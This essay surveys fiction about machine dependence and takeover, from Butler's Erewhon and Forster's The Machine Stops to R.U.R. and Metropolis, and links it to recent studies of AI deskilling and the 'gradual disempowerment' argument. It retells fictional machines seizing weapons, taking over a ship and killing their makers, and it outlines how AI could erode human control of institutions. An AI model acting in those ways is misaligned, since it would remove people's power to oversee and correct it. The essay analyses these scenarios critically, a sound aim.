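# Machine dependence and machine takeover in fiction, from The Machine Stops (1909) to The Terminator (1984)

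## The works and the questions to ask of them

Fiction about people losing control of their affairs to machines they built became familiar in the twentieth century. The works that set its main patterns run from E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), a short story in which humanity lives underground in the care of one worldwide machine, to James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), in which a defence computer starts a nuclear war. Some of the machines in these works hate people and others are devoted to them. Several of the works end in slaughter, and in at least one almost nobody notices that anything has changed.

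Eleven works carry most of the ideas.

| Year | Work | Who loses control of what |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | *The Machine Stops*, story by E. M. Forster | All of humanity loses the ability to live without an apparatus that no one any longer understands |
| 1920 | *R.U.R.*, play by Karel Čapek | A factory's managers, and then everyone else, lose control of the artificial workers who do the world's labour |
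| 1927 | *Metropolis*, film by Fritz Lang | The master of a city loses control of a robot meant to mislead the workers |
| 1947 | *With Folded Hands*, story by Jack Williamson | People lose the running of their own lives to robots that protect them from every harm |
| 1950 | *The Evitable Conflict*, story by Isaac Asimov | Governments and firms lose the direction of the world economy to the computers that plan it |
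| 1966 | *Colossus*, novel by D. F. Jones | An American president loses command of the country's nuclear missiles to a defence computer |
| 1968 | *2001: A Space Odyssey*, film by Stanley Kubrick | Astronauts lose control of their ship to its computer |
| 1970 | *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, film of Jones's novel | Washington and Moscow lose their missiles to two computers that join forces |
| 1973 | *Westworld*, film by Michael Crichton | The engineers of an amusement park lose control of its robot performers |
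| 1983 | *WarGames*, film by John Badham | American officers lose control of a war-gaming computer that is trying to launch their missiles |
| 1984 | *The Terminator*, film by James Cameron | Humanity loses its weapons, and most of its people, to the network that ran its defences |

These works are a small selection from a very large literature. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Dihal drew on 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear, with control as the factor between them. For example, people hope for a life free of work but fear becoming redundant, and they hope AI will give them power over others but fear it will turn on them. The fear of redundancy is closer to Forster's story and the fear of AI turning on people is closer to *The Terminator*, but the two fears are easy to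 confuse.

### Dependence, takeover and revolt

Machine dependence means that people can no longer do without a machine, whether or not the machine has goals of its own. The Machine in Forster's story is the clearest example. It feeds, clothes and houses everyone on earth, and after some centuries they have neither the strength nor the desire to live any other way. But Forster gives the Machine no goals, and a human committee still publishes the rules. The people die at the end because the apparatus that repairs the Machine has fallen into disrepair.

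Machine takeover is a change after which machines, rather than people, make the decisions that govern human affairs. Jones's *Colossus* reverses the situation in Forster's story. The country managed without its defence computer until the president switched it on, and could do so again if the computer allowed it. Colossus rules because it controls the missiles, not because anyone needs it for food or air.

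Machine revolt is a takeover in which machines made to serve turn on their makers by force. The model is *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that gave English the word "robot". Taylor and Dorin (2018) summarise the plot in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines. A factory makes artificial people without feelings, from biochemical material, as cheap replacements for human workers. One of its scientists tries giving some of them pain and irritability, and the robots come to despise their masters and rise against them. Revolt therefore requires a history of service and some grievance or purpose that outgrows it, neither of which dependence requires. In a chapter discussed in Henrickson's (2020) review of the essay collection *AI Narratives*, Kanta Dihal argues that such plots are less about technology than about a much older subject, intelligent people whom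 others use as tools.

The line between revolt and other kinds of takeover is not perfectly sharp, since Colossus also kills to get its way. But the president had already given Colossus its weapons, while Čapek's robots have to besiege a factory for the one thing they lack, the formula for making more of themselves. The line between dependence and takeover matters more in practice. Switching off Colossus would end the trouble, so the computer prevents it, but switching off Forster's Machine would cause a disaster because people depend on it to live.

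### Samuel Butler's argument

Dependence might also turn into a takeover gradually, with no battle or identifiable date. That idea is older than any work in the table and comes from Samuel Butler (1835–1902), an English author who spent about five years in New Zealand as a young man. Taylor and Dorin recount that he read Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after arriving there in 1859. The book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes an anonymous dialogue for and against Darwin's theory that Butler published in a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, in late 1862. On 13 June 1863, The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

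In a 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled rewriting and enlarging the letter twice, first for a London paper in 1865 and then for the novel, which appeared at the end of March 1872. Erewhon (roughly "nowhere" backwards) is a hidden country whose people have done away with most of their machinery. The narrator learns why when he translates "The Book of the Machines", the learned professor's treatise that persuaded them.

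Butler's argument starts from the speed at which machines improve. In the letter in The Press, he sets the lever, the ancestor of all machinery, beside the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, and compares that advance with the slow change of plants and animals. He suggests that selection is at work in both cases, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection among machines. The professor in *Erewhon* supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and points out that machines have made their great strides in the last thousand and that the world may last another twenty million. He is frightened by the rate of change and by the absence of any comparable improvement in people. No existing machine frightens him, because the engines of his time are to future ones as the early reptiles are to man.

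In the chapters headed *The Machines*, the professor gives several ingenious replies to the objection that engines are not alive and cannot breed. Machines already make other machines, he argues. They need people's help, but red clover needs the humble bee to reproduce, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. No steam engine has ever built a whole steam engine, but each of its parts has its own special makers, so an engine is more like a city than an animal. This is the weakest part of the argument, because engineers, unlike bees, seem to have a say in whether the things they help to reproduce should exist.

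Butler may have known this. Some reviewers read the chapters as a joke at Darwin's expense. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied it, said he deeply admired Darwin, and hinted that his real target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in another book, which he declined to name. It is therefore unclear how much of the zoology he meant seriously, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

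The second step is that people come to serve machines by tending them. The stoker cooks for the engine, and colliers, pitmen, coal merchants and the crews of coal trains and coal ships supply the fuel. The professor suspects that more people already look after machines than look after people. He writes in *The Machines* that machines "serve that they may rule", but he describes this as the result of commercial competition, not a plot. Machines cannot struggle against one another for survival, so their owners do it for them. A manufacturer who keeps inferior engines, or will not invest in better ones, falls behind and may be ruined.

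The engine driver's position is similar. In the closing chapter of *The Machines* the professor allows that a driver can stop the train whenever he pleases, unlike the engine, which must go when the steam is up. But the driver chooses to stop only where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line, because he depends on his employers for food and warmth much as the engine depends on its stoker for coal. Apart from the talk of stomachs and organs, this is a fairly strong claim about markets and wages. If everyone who refuses a machine loses out to someone who accepts it, people have little freedom to refuse.

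The third step concerns withdrawal. The professor reckons that the human race would be extinct in six weeks if it lost every machine, down to the knife and the lever, along with the knowledge of how to make them and all machine-made food. He does not propose this extreme case, and steam is his better example. Steam power has made the population grow, and suddenly removing it would be like doubling the population overnight without adding any food. Each year of use therefore makes stopping more harmful. Yet stopping does not look impossible in any single year, because machines turn from servants into masters in steps too small to notice, and each step brings cheaper food and clothing.

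The professor's opponents accept nearly all of this and are untroubled by it. They argue that machines will need people to feed and repair them, and so will treat people as people treat horses and dogs, with a good deal of kindness. Butler had offered the same reassurance, apparently in his own voice, in his letter in The Press. The professor replies only that the thought of anything superseding his race horrifies him and would make him lose his self-respect. This expresses his values but does not refute the prediction that machines will treat people kindly.

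The letter's ending also has a gap. Butler calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if anyone thinks this impossible, the impossibility proves that servitude has already begun. But it proves only dependence, since a city cannot give up its waterworks either, though they do not govern it. Butler needs the second step to get from dependence to rule, that machines (or the competition to own them) also dictate how people must spend their days, and he mostly asserts this rather than measuring it.

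*Erewhon* contains one serious reply to the professor. A second writer maintains that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred passengers can own at once. In Taylor and Dorin's account, Butler had already tried out this view in another letter to The Press in 1865. If this view is right, there is no rival race to fear. But the limbs belong to some people and not to others. The second writer concedes that only millionaires have the full set, and a stoker who feeds somebody else's engine is hardly extending his own arm. The second writer's one worry is that machines will make strength unnecessary and the human body will waste away. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, later built a story around people with such bodies, and the mathematician Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* in 1951.

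### What the Erewhonians did

In Butler's *Erewhon*, the professor persuades the country to destroy its recent inventions. He asks for the destruction of everything invented in the past three hundred years, and would have liked to go back another two hundred. After years of wrangling, much of it over a mangle that washerwomen are fond of, the country settles on 271 years, which just excludes the mangle. The law also forbids all further invention by treating anyone who improves a machine as having typhus fever, since illness is a crime in Erewhon.

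A civil war followed between machinists and anti-machinists, and the narrator says it killed about half the population. The anti-machinists won with the most advanced weapons available, including several they invented for the war. Then they burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics. About five hundred years later, the narrator travels along a road that used to be a railway, and the authorities want his watch for a museum.

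### Three questions

Three questions distinguish the later works. The first is how people handed over control. In *Colossus* a president does it with one order, so there is a moment when somebody could have refused, whereas there is no such moment in Butler, whose manufacturers do it by buying one engine after another.

What does the machine want? Forster's Machine wants nothing, and Čapek's robots want their masters dead. Williamson's robots want people to be safe, but protect them by taking away their freedom.

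Can people undo the change? The answers to the other two questions don't settle this one, since a machine that has no aims may be harder to give up than one that intends harm. In *2001* the surviving astronaut disconnects the computer. The Erewhonians also got rid of their machines, but half the population died, and by the professor's reasoning a later generation would have suffered greater losses.

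## Dependence without a ruler in The Machine Stops

Butler's professor predicted that people would come to depend on machines in steps too small to notice. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, published in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909, is set near the end of such a process and describes the last steps in detail. The story contains a fairly exact argument about how people can lose control of a machine that isn't trying to control them. Later readers have also treated it as a forecast of the internet or as a picture of society in general.

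### Life in the Machine

Everyone in the story lives alone underground, in identical small six-sided rooms. Vashti, the main character, presses buttons to get food, clothing, music, a hot bath or a bed. A round plate shows her the faces of friends on other continents, and she knows several thousand people this way. From her armchair she gives ten-minute lectures on Australian music to listeners in their own armchairs. She has no hair or teeth and totters when she walks. People never touch one another, and Vashti is furious when an air-ship attendant puts out a hand to steady her.

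A Central Committee publishes the Book of the Machine, a manual that lists which button to press in any situation. People need a permit and a respirator to visit the earth's surface, where the air is supposed to kill anyone who breathes it. Serious offenders face Homelessness, which means expulsion to the surface without a respirator.

Vashti's son Kuno lives on the other side of the world. He has found his own way to the surface, up an old ventilation shaft, and the Committee has threatened him with Homelessness for it. He persuades his mother to travel to his room because he will not tell her about this through the Machine.

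### The steps

On the way to the air-ship, the man in front of Vashti drops his Book. In the rooms, the floor lifts a dropped Book, but the gangway does not. The man feels the muscles of his arm and leaves the Book where it is. Someone remarks that they will be late, and Vashti treads on the pages as she boards. The air-ships fly almost empty. Earlier generations built them, and their descendants keep them running because that is easier than stopping them.

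Some years after the visit, the authorities abolish respirators. Few people used them, and advanced thinkers considered trips to the surface vulgar. Some lecturers complain that they can no longer study their subjects, but they give in when they find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when compiled from earlier lectures on the sea. A celebrated speaker even warns his audience against first-hand ideas. The decision affects almost nobody at the time, but it removes the only lawful means of leaving.

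Worship returns next, and people like Vashti, who had long kissed her Book in private, begin to pray openly. Officially the Machine is still a human tool, and everyone avoids the word "religion", but anyone who rejects the minimum creed risks Homelessness. Meanwhile the people who tend the Machine become more efficient at their own duties but understand less of their neighbours', until nobody in the world "understood the monster as a whole". The original designers left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion.

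Then small things go wrong. Gasping sighs spoil Vashti's music, and she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest. The Committee answers that it will forward her complaint in its turn. When she asks whether others have complained, it refuses to answer because the question is "unmechanical". After a while she hears the sighs as part of the melody. People also get used to mouldy artificial fruit and stinking bath water. But they cannot get used to going without sleep, and when the beds stop arriving they talk of sabotage and of killing the culprit. The Committee calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The light and air grow worse, communication fails all over the world, and the people underground die.

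As an argument, the story runs roughly as follows:

1. Handing each task to the Machine is convenient at the time.
2. People lose the abilities they stop using, including the ability to go and look at things for themselves.
3. The work of running the Machine splits into parts until nobody understands the whole.
4. People hand over repair as well, so the upkeep of the Machine depends on another part of the Machine.
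5. When that part fails, nobody can mend it and nobody can live without it.

### Testing the steps

Convenience explains the dropped Book and the respirators, but Forster's society also uses force. Officials examine every infant at birth and kill those likely to become too strong. The Committee refuses Kuno's request to become a father because it does not want more people like him. Around the exits to the surface lie the bones of people expelled after a "Great Rebellion", which Forster mentions once and never explains. Many people, then, once resisted and lost, and their descendants are weak partly because of a breeding policy.

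In Forster's story, no one really decides policy. The narrator says that crediting the Central Committee with the new religion or the end of respirators takes a very narrow view. The Committee announced them, but it was yielding to some pressure whose origin nobody knew. Butler's explanation, competition between manufacturers, was better. Forster's world has no visible competition of that kind, and his narrator blames a desire for comfort, which is a weaker force because a man who picks up his own Book loses nothing by it.

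The loss of unused abilities is easier to believe, although Kuno's case complicates it. He regains his sense of distance by walking up and down a railway platform, and after days of exercises he can hold a pillow at arm's length for many minutes. He is stronger than most people to begin with, but he recovers far faster than the generations it took for these abilities to decline. He still can't breathe the surface air safely, however. When he reaches the surface, blood pours from his nose and ears, and he survives by sipping the artificial air that escapes from the shaft. People can regain some lost abilities by practice, but dependence is permanent only where no one alive in the story can regain the ability.

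Every advanced society divides knowledge among specialists. Probably nobody fully understands a large city's water, power and food supply, but cities work well enough because specialists can question each other and go to see what has broken. Forster removes both safeguards. Complaints go through a single channel, and complainers learn nothing from it about each other, while educated people hold direct observation in contempt. The Machine is dangerous because nobody could find out how the whole works even if they wanted to, which is a stronger premise than the narrator's remark that nobody understood "the monster as a whole."

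People in "The Machine Stops" notice every defect, complain bitterly, get no result, and adjust. This seems plausible for small faults that develop slowly, particularly among people who have nothing to compare them with. It is less plausible where customers can switch suppliers, which Vashti cannot do because one supplier provides everything. When the beds fail to appear, the failure is bad enough to overcome people's apathy, but by then protest is useless. The authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the workings of the central power station, which is in France. The argument therefore doesn't require people to miss the decline, only to tolerate small failures until they have lost the skills to deal with a large one.

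Dependence alone would make a failure painful, but this one kills everyone because of an unstated condition: they all depend on the same system, with the same power station and repair service. The door of Vashti's room works on a simple hinge with no connection to the station in France, and it still opens at the end. If the air supply had been as independent as the door, some cities might have survived and sent help to others.

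The Homeless are the largest problem for the conclusion that humanity dies with the Machine. Vashti is sure that nobody can live on the surface. Kuno tells her that a woman came to help him there and was killed by one of the Machine's repair devices. As he is dying, he says he has seen and spoken to others, who are hiding in the mist and the ferns until the civilisation below ends. If he is right, the human race survives because the authorities expelled the people who did not fit in. Expulsion was their harshest punishment, and it created the only population that does not need the Machine.

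All this rests on Kuno's word, and Forster does not explain how people who left the same rooms could live in air that nearly killed Kuno. But the story does limit its argument. It shows that the Machine's users cannot survive its failure and leaves open the fate of everyone else. Vashti expects some fool to start the Machine again. Kuno answers that humanity has learnt its lesson, but he gives no reason, and the survivors had the least to do with the mistake.

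### Whether the Machine wants anything

Kuno comes close to describing the Machine as a ruler in a long speech to his mother. He says that people built it to do their will and can no longer make it obey. It has robbed them of touch and the sense of space, he says, and now it forces them to worship it. He says that it develops along its own lines, that people are only blood corpuscles in its arteries, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die."

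Even taken literally, this is a charge of indifference more than malice. It also implies that the Machine still needs people, and Butler's more optimistic opponents counted on that need to protect humanity.

Kuno's capture is the best evidence for something worse than dependence. After he climbs out through a ventilation shaft, the Mending Apparatus seals the gap he made in the tunnel, and the flow of air stops. His respirator disappears. Long white worms then come out of the shaft, wrap themselves round his legs and drag him down. Kuno feels that something evil is at work. But the worms also carry off brushwood, bundles of fern and everything else in the hollow that they can move, which looks like a repair system clearing up after a leak, unable to tell people from plants. The worms kill a woman who comes to help Kuno, while he wakes up safely in his own room. Forster never says whether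 anybody ordered her death or his return.

After an unsuccessful lecture, Vashti sometimes asks for Euthanasia. The Machine always refuses, because the rules do not let the death rate rise above the birth rate. It regulates the population as a thermostat regulates temperature, so its refusals are not evidence that it cares whether she lives.

The story's ending is the strongest evidence against the Machine having a hidden purpose. A machine that wanted to survive would surely maintain its own repair system before anything else, and one that wanted to rule would have no reason to let its subjects suffocate. Forster's Machine does nothing to save itself. Only humans speak on its behalf, such as the lecturer who tells his audience that going without beds would be the wish of the Machine. A critic in the magazine Strange Horizons credits Forster with seeing that constraint does not always come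 from evil leaders. That seems right, though Forster's people do have leaders, who have no more control than anyone else.

### Wells's utopia

Forster later described the story as a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's "earlier heavens". Critics disagree about which one he meant. Glenn (2019), in *Best 1909 Adventures (7)*, names *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), a novel set in a many-tiered London. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Forster, E M* names *A Modern Utopia* (1905). So does Seamus Flaherty (2020), who argues in *History* that Forster answered that book at almost every level, from its state control of the family to its policy of expelling offenders.

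There is a strong case that Forster was responding to Wells's *A Modern Utopia* (1905), which describes a planet like Earth under a single World State, where machines have nearly abolished hard labour. "There appears no limit to the invasion of life by the machine," Wells writes approvingly. He claims that if people arranged their social affairs as well as they build an electric tram, they could get rid of most pain, fear and anxiety. Flaherty holds that Forster set out to show such a society making all three worse.

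The inn bedroom in H. G. Wells's *A Modern Utopia* is much like Vashti's room. Six switches heat the floor, mattress and walls, a machine dispenses soap, and used towels drop down a shaft. The guest finds that there is not a minute's work left for anyone to do. But Wells's room has windows that frame the mountains and a bowl of Alpine flowers on the sill. Vashti's room has no window, and when the Himalayas come into view from the air-ship, she asks the attendant to cover the glass.

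The attack is unfair in one respect, because Wells had seen the danger. A character in his book explains that in conditions of security and abundance an untrained person tends "to become lazy faster than his work can be reduced". The volunteers who run the World State, called samurai, therefore live under a strict rule. They must stay fit, and they may not keep servants, so they shave and dress themselves, carry their own food to the table and clean their own rooms. They also spend a week each year alone in the wilderness, according to The Daily Omnivore's *A Modern Utopia* (2014), a summary of the book. Laboratories attached to every local power station help protect knowledge. Wells was proposing that people deliberately practise the abilities they would otherwise lose through comfort.

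The dispute is therefore about whether such a discipline would last, and Wells's own text partly supports Forster. Few samurai still practise sword-play, as they once did. Until about fifty years before the narrator's visit, they also spent a fortnight of every year marching with heavy loads and sleeping in the open, but they gave this up because war was over for good. These decisions were sensible, and by the standards of Vashti's friends the abolition of respirators was sensible too. A rule that tells people to keep up a difficult skill becomes harder to defend the longer nobody has needed the skill.

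### Machines that never break down

Twenty-five years after Forster, the American writer John W. Campbell imagined a world whose troubles could not be blamed on bad engineering, because the engineering was perfect. In *Twilight* (Campbell, 1934), a scientist from the year 3059 accidentally travels seven million years into the future and describes what he found there to a driver who picks him up in 1932.

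He first comes to a city that has been empty for roughly 150,000 to 300,000 years. The lights go on when he enters a house, a restaurant serves him a fresh meal, and a taxi starts at once. Caretaker machines maintain all the others. If they cannot repair one on the spot, a truck brings an identical replacement and takes the faulty one to a workshop, where other machines rebuild it. Machines order raw materials from other cities and ship freight between the planets, although nobody is there to use the goods.

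The few remaining people are gentle and live for up to three thousand years. Their minds are far more powerful than the traveller's, and one of them does elaborate calculus in his head, but only when asked. They have almost no curiosity left, and the traveller learns more in six months than they have learned in two or three thousand years. They know what moving a certain lever does, but not why. Their ancestors had machines that could think, but somebody switched them off long ago and nobody remembers how to start them.

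Much of Forster's argument holds even if the machines never break down. Campbell's people have lost their abilities and their understanding and could not do without the machines, yet nothing ever fails, so there is no disaster at the end. Divided knowledge is fatal only if the repair system can fail, and Campbell's machines repair each other in a circle, so each has another to repair it. Campbell simply assumes this works, though a repair system that runs unsupervised for millions of years must cope with every fault its designers failed to foresee.

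The people in *Twilight* are dying out all the same. In a city of a hundred thousand, one child is born each month. The story does not clearly blame the machines for this. The traveller connects the people's loneliness with their extermination of almost every other form of life. They began with disease and insects, and then could not stop the extinctions because each loss upset the balance of the rest. So the story is weak evidence that comfort would kill a population. It is better read as a separate objection to dependence, that people who never need to find anything out would lose something valuable even if they stayed safe and well fed forever. Someone who cares only about survival can ignore that objection, but not Forster's.

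Before he leaves, the traveller restarts five of the thinking machines, connects them and orders them to build a machine with the curiosity that people have lost. The remedy is odd because he has no plan to make the people themselves curious again. If the machines succeed, they will have taken over the last human ability, and the city will have its first machine that might want something.

### Skill loss among people who use AI

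Forster and Campbell both assumed that people lose abilities they stop using. Researchers have begun to measure this in people who work with AI. The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool at the end of 2021 and then used it for only some examinations. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

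A fall of six percentage points in three months is large, and it fits Forster's concern with what people can do when the machine is off. But the study was observational. The two periods involved different patients, and the centres were busier in the second, so tiredness or haste may explain part of the drop. Three months of data also cannot show whether the doctors' skill would keep falling or level off, or how quickly it would return with practice.

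Randomised trials avoid the first of these problems, though they mostly test people who are learning a skill for the first time. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints in place of answers, or with only their books and notes. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% better than the students without AI, and the hint group 127% better. In a later exam without help, the chatbot group scored 17% worse than the students who had practised without AI, while the hint group scored about the same as those students.

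Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish the task significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who only had it write the code.

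These trials support the second step in Forster's argument, but they also suggest that it is not inevitable. Students who got hints kept most of their learning and did far better during practice. How much skill people lose seems to depend heavily on how they use the machine. Vashti's society never tried to use its Machine in a way that preserved skill, while Wells's samurai rule was meant to ensure that people did. The trials measure individuals over hours or months, so they don't test the later steps, in which a whole society loses the knowledge of how its systems work and then the ability to repair them.

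### Gradual disempowerment

The closest modern argument to Forster's is about whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and co-authors argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without a sudden leap in capability or a hostile system. They start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer these institutions openly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they cannot neglect people for long. As AI takes over those roles, institutions need people less, and people also become less able to steer them, since those who contribute little have little to bargain with. Losing influence in one area then makes it harder to resist losing it in others.

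Kuno made the same point when he said that the Machine would let people die if it could work without them. In *The Machine Stops* it cannot, so its need for attendants still gives them some protection. Kulveit and co-authors describe what happens when that need goes away. They also give a more convincing cause than the love of comfort in Forster's story, because firms and states that use AI can outcompete those that refuse it, much as in Butler's account of the steam-engine owners.

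*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a risk classification, treats gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk with many actors, in which minor disruptions weaken a society until one critical event brings on catastrophe. The sighing music and missing beds in Forster's story fit this description fairly well. In the pathway the paper models, AI displaces people from their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to live. The paper recommends managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. Forster's story suggests a limit to the second recommendation, since everybody in it has food, shelter, medicine and company but no say in how their society runs.

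*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism of the account by Kulveit and co-authors and a similar one by Kasirzadeh. It identifies a shared assumption of gradual accounts, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. This is open to doubt because advanced technology depends on laboratories, supply chains and stable government, and a society that is losing control of its own affairs may not keep these going. Forster's Machine fails for roughly this reason. If so, disempowerment might stall before it was complete, although in Forster's story the stall kills everyone underground. Campbell's machines, by contrast, maintain themselves without human help, and the real case moves closer to his as AI systems take over more of AI research and upkeep.

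People might not see the change coming in time to stop it, because each step looks harmless when they take it. In The Machine Stops, most people would probably have voted to abolish respirators. A government that holds back alone also puts itself at a disadvantage. Kulveit and co-authors still do not think the outcome is inevitable. They call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and much more research, and they admit that all this would take substantial effort.

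The most hopeful answer is that AI could help people keep their influence by warning them when they are losing it and arguing for their interests. Vashti had no such help. Her Book showed her which button to press, and the Committee would not even tell her whether others had complained. An AI adviser could do much better if its makers had succeeded at alignment, which means making a system's aims and conduct match what people intend. But people would still have to judge its advice without the machine's help, which is the sort of ability that the doctors and students in the recent studies had begun to lose or never acquired.

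## Workers who revolt in R.U.R. and Metropolis

Forster's Machine kills people by breaking down. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), people come to depend on artificial workers, who kill them on purpose while still in working order. Dependence and revolt have separate causes in the play, and its characters argue about which matters more.

### What the robots are

Čapek's robots are made of something close to flesh. The firm's founder, old Rossum, discovers a substance that behaves like living matter although its chemistry is different. He wants to prove that God is unnecessary, so he spends ten years copying a man in every detail, and the result lives for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, leaves out what he thinks a worker can do without, including happiness, piano-playing and nearly all sense of pain, and keeps strength and intelligence. The factory mixes the paste for a thousand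 robots in one batch and spins their nerves and veins in a mill. The best robots last about twenty years.

In the English version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the robots look so human that Helena Glory, a president's daughter who comes to the factory to campaign for their liberation, mistakes a robot typist for a woman and the managers for robots. The translators cut a robot leader named Damon and, according to Kinyon's *The Phenomenology of Robots* (1999), gave some of his lines to another leader, Radius.

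Čapek thought of calling the workers *labori* but found the word bookish, and his brother Josef, a painter, suggested "robots" instead. Bolton (2024) retells the story in *Prove You’re Not a Robot* but doubts the usual etymology, which derives "robot" directly from the Czech *robota*. He thinks Josef was probably replacing a Latin root with a Slavic one. "Robot" and *robota* are closely related in any case. *Robota* meant hard or unwilling work, and in particular the days of labour that serfs owed their lords until the Austrian Empire abolished the system after the revolutions of 1848.

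Domin, the general manager, tells Helena that the best worker is the cheapest one. A robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs 150 dollars with its clothes, down from 10,000 dollars fifteen years earlier. Running it costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. Domin hopes robots will end poverty and free everyone from drudgery. Busman, who runs the business side, says robots will spread whether or not anyone shares that hope, because any factory that doesn't buy them will go under. Samuel Butler had described the same pressure on the owners of steam engines.

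### From cheap labour to massacre

In the first act the firm has already sent half a million robots to grow corn in Argentina, and the managers accept that every worker in the world will lose their job. In the second act, ten years later, Helena recalls that American workers rose against the robots and smashed them. People gave the robots firearms to use against the workers, and governments then turned the robots into soldiers and fought many wars. Week-old newspapers report that robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, and that robot infantry has fired on a crowd in Madrid. Helena assumes that a commander ordered the killing of the civilians. If so, robots kill hundreds of thousands of people out of obedience before any of them rebels.

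The newspapers also report another week without a recorded birth anywhere. Gall, the head of research, can suggest only that people have become superfluous and that Nature might almost have taken offence. This is not a biological explanation, but the lack of births means that humanity was dying out before the revolt, as Jordan points out in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*. Universities have petitioned the firm to limit robot production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering more. Nobody has called for a complete stop. Gall says people would stone anyone who did.

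Then robots in Havre form an organisation and appeal to robots everywhere. The managers are anxious, but they have old Rossum's manuscript, the only instructions for making robots, and expect to use it to dictate terms. When the mail boat arrives exactly on time, they decide that the danger is over. Domin announces plans for a factory in every country, producing robots of different colours and languages who will hate one another. But the boat was on time because robots had sailed it, and it carries only leaflets ordering robots to kill every human being, spare the factories and go back to work.

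That same morning, Helena burned both copies of the manuscript with the recipe for making robots, hoping to close the factory. The revolt is already worldwide, but the burning leaves the besieged managers with nothing to trade for their lives. In the third act, before they find out, they vote to offer the robots the recipe. Busman proposes shelling the factory once they are at sea, but Domin refuses to cheat the robots. After Helena confesses, Busman tries to buy them off with half a billion in cash and dies on the electrified fence. The robots storm the house and spare only Alquist, the builder, because he works with his hands.

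In the epilogue, a year later, the robots have mined a billion tons of coal and have no room left for everything they have made. Eight million of them have died, and their machines produce only shapeless clods instead of new robots. The rest expect to die out within twenty years. At the end, two young robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

Butler's optimists had argued that machines would treat people kindly because they would need them. Čapek's robots do need people, since nobody else knows how to make robots, but they don't realise this in time and kill them. Such a need protects people only if the machines know about it. The managers meant to use the secret of making robots as a last-minute threat from the safety of a ship. Domin had noticed signs of trouble six months earlier, early enough to order a gunboat, but he did not use that time to bargain.

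### Numbers or character

During the siege the managers argue about who is to blame. Gall confesses that three years earlier he secretly changed the robots' bodies, mainly to make them more irritable. Helena admits that she talked him into it, because she thought robots who were a little more human would understand people and couldn't hate them. Gall altered a few hundred robots, about one in a million, so Busman concludes that the change didn't matter. He blames the number of robots instead. He argues that they were bound to become stronger than people some day, and that the managers could not have limited production because demand controls output.

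Busman is right that the robots' numbers made the revolt possible. By the second act they fill the armies, do most of the work, and outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. But their numbers don't explain why robots that had wanted nothing came to want to rule. They had been numerous and armed for years, and had fired on whomever their owners chose.

Busman's arithmetic also leaves out the robots' obedience. The leaflets order robots to act on receipt, and ordinary robots have only ever followed orders. A few hundred robots with wishes of their own can therefore direct hundreds of millions that have none. Owners bought robots for their obedience, which is just as useful to anyone else who learns to give the orders.

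Gall's explanation is incomplete too. Long before his change, a robot would occasionally throw down its work and gnash its teeth. The managers called this "robot's cramp", treated it as a manufacturing fault and sent the robot to the stamping mill, while Helena thought it was a sign of a soul. Bolton notes that Čapek leaves it unclear how much of the robots' later behaviour Gall caused. The firm was also developing pain nerves for commercial reasons, because robots who felt no pain kept damaging themselves. It might eventually have produced more sensitive robots even if Helena had never visited.

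The plot does put a lot of the blame on Helena. Besides asking for the robots to be changed, she saves Radius from the stamping mill just after he has told her that he wants to be master over people. Later she holds back the engineer about to shoot him. But sparing one angry robot would have mattered far less if robots hadn't already held the weapons and the factories.

### Metropolis, where a robot leads people

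Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) also has a robot and a workers' revolt, but its workers are human. They live beneath a rich city and tend its machines. A young woman named Maria tells them to be patient and wait for a mediator. Joh Fredersen, the master of the city, wants to destroy their trust in her, so he has the inventor Rotwang give a metal robot her face. The false Maria urges the workers to wreck the machines. They do, which floods the district where they have left their children. The real Maria and Fredersen's son Freder rescue the children, the workers burn the robot at the stake, and Freder persuades his father and the workers' foreman to shake hands.

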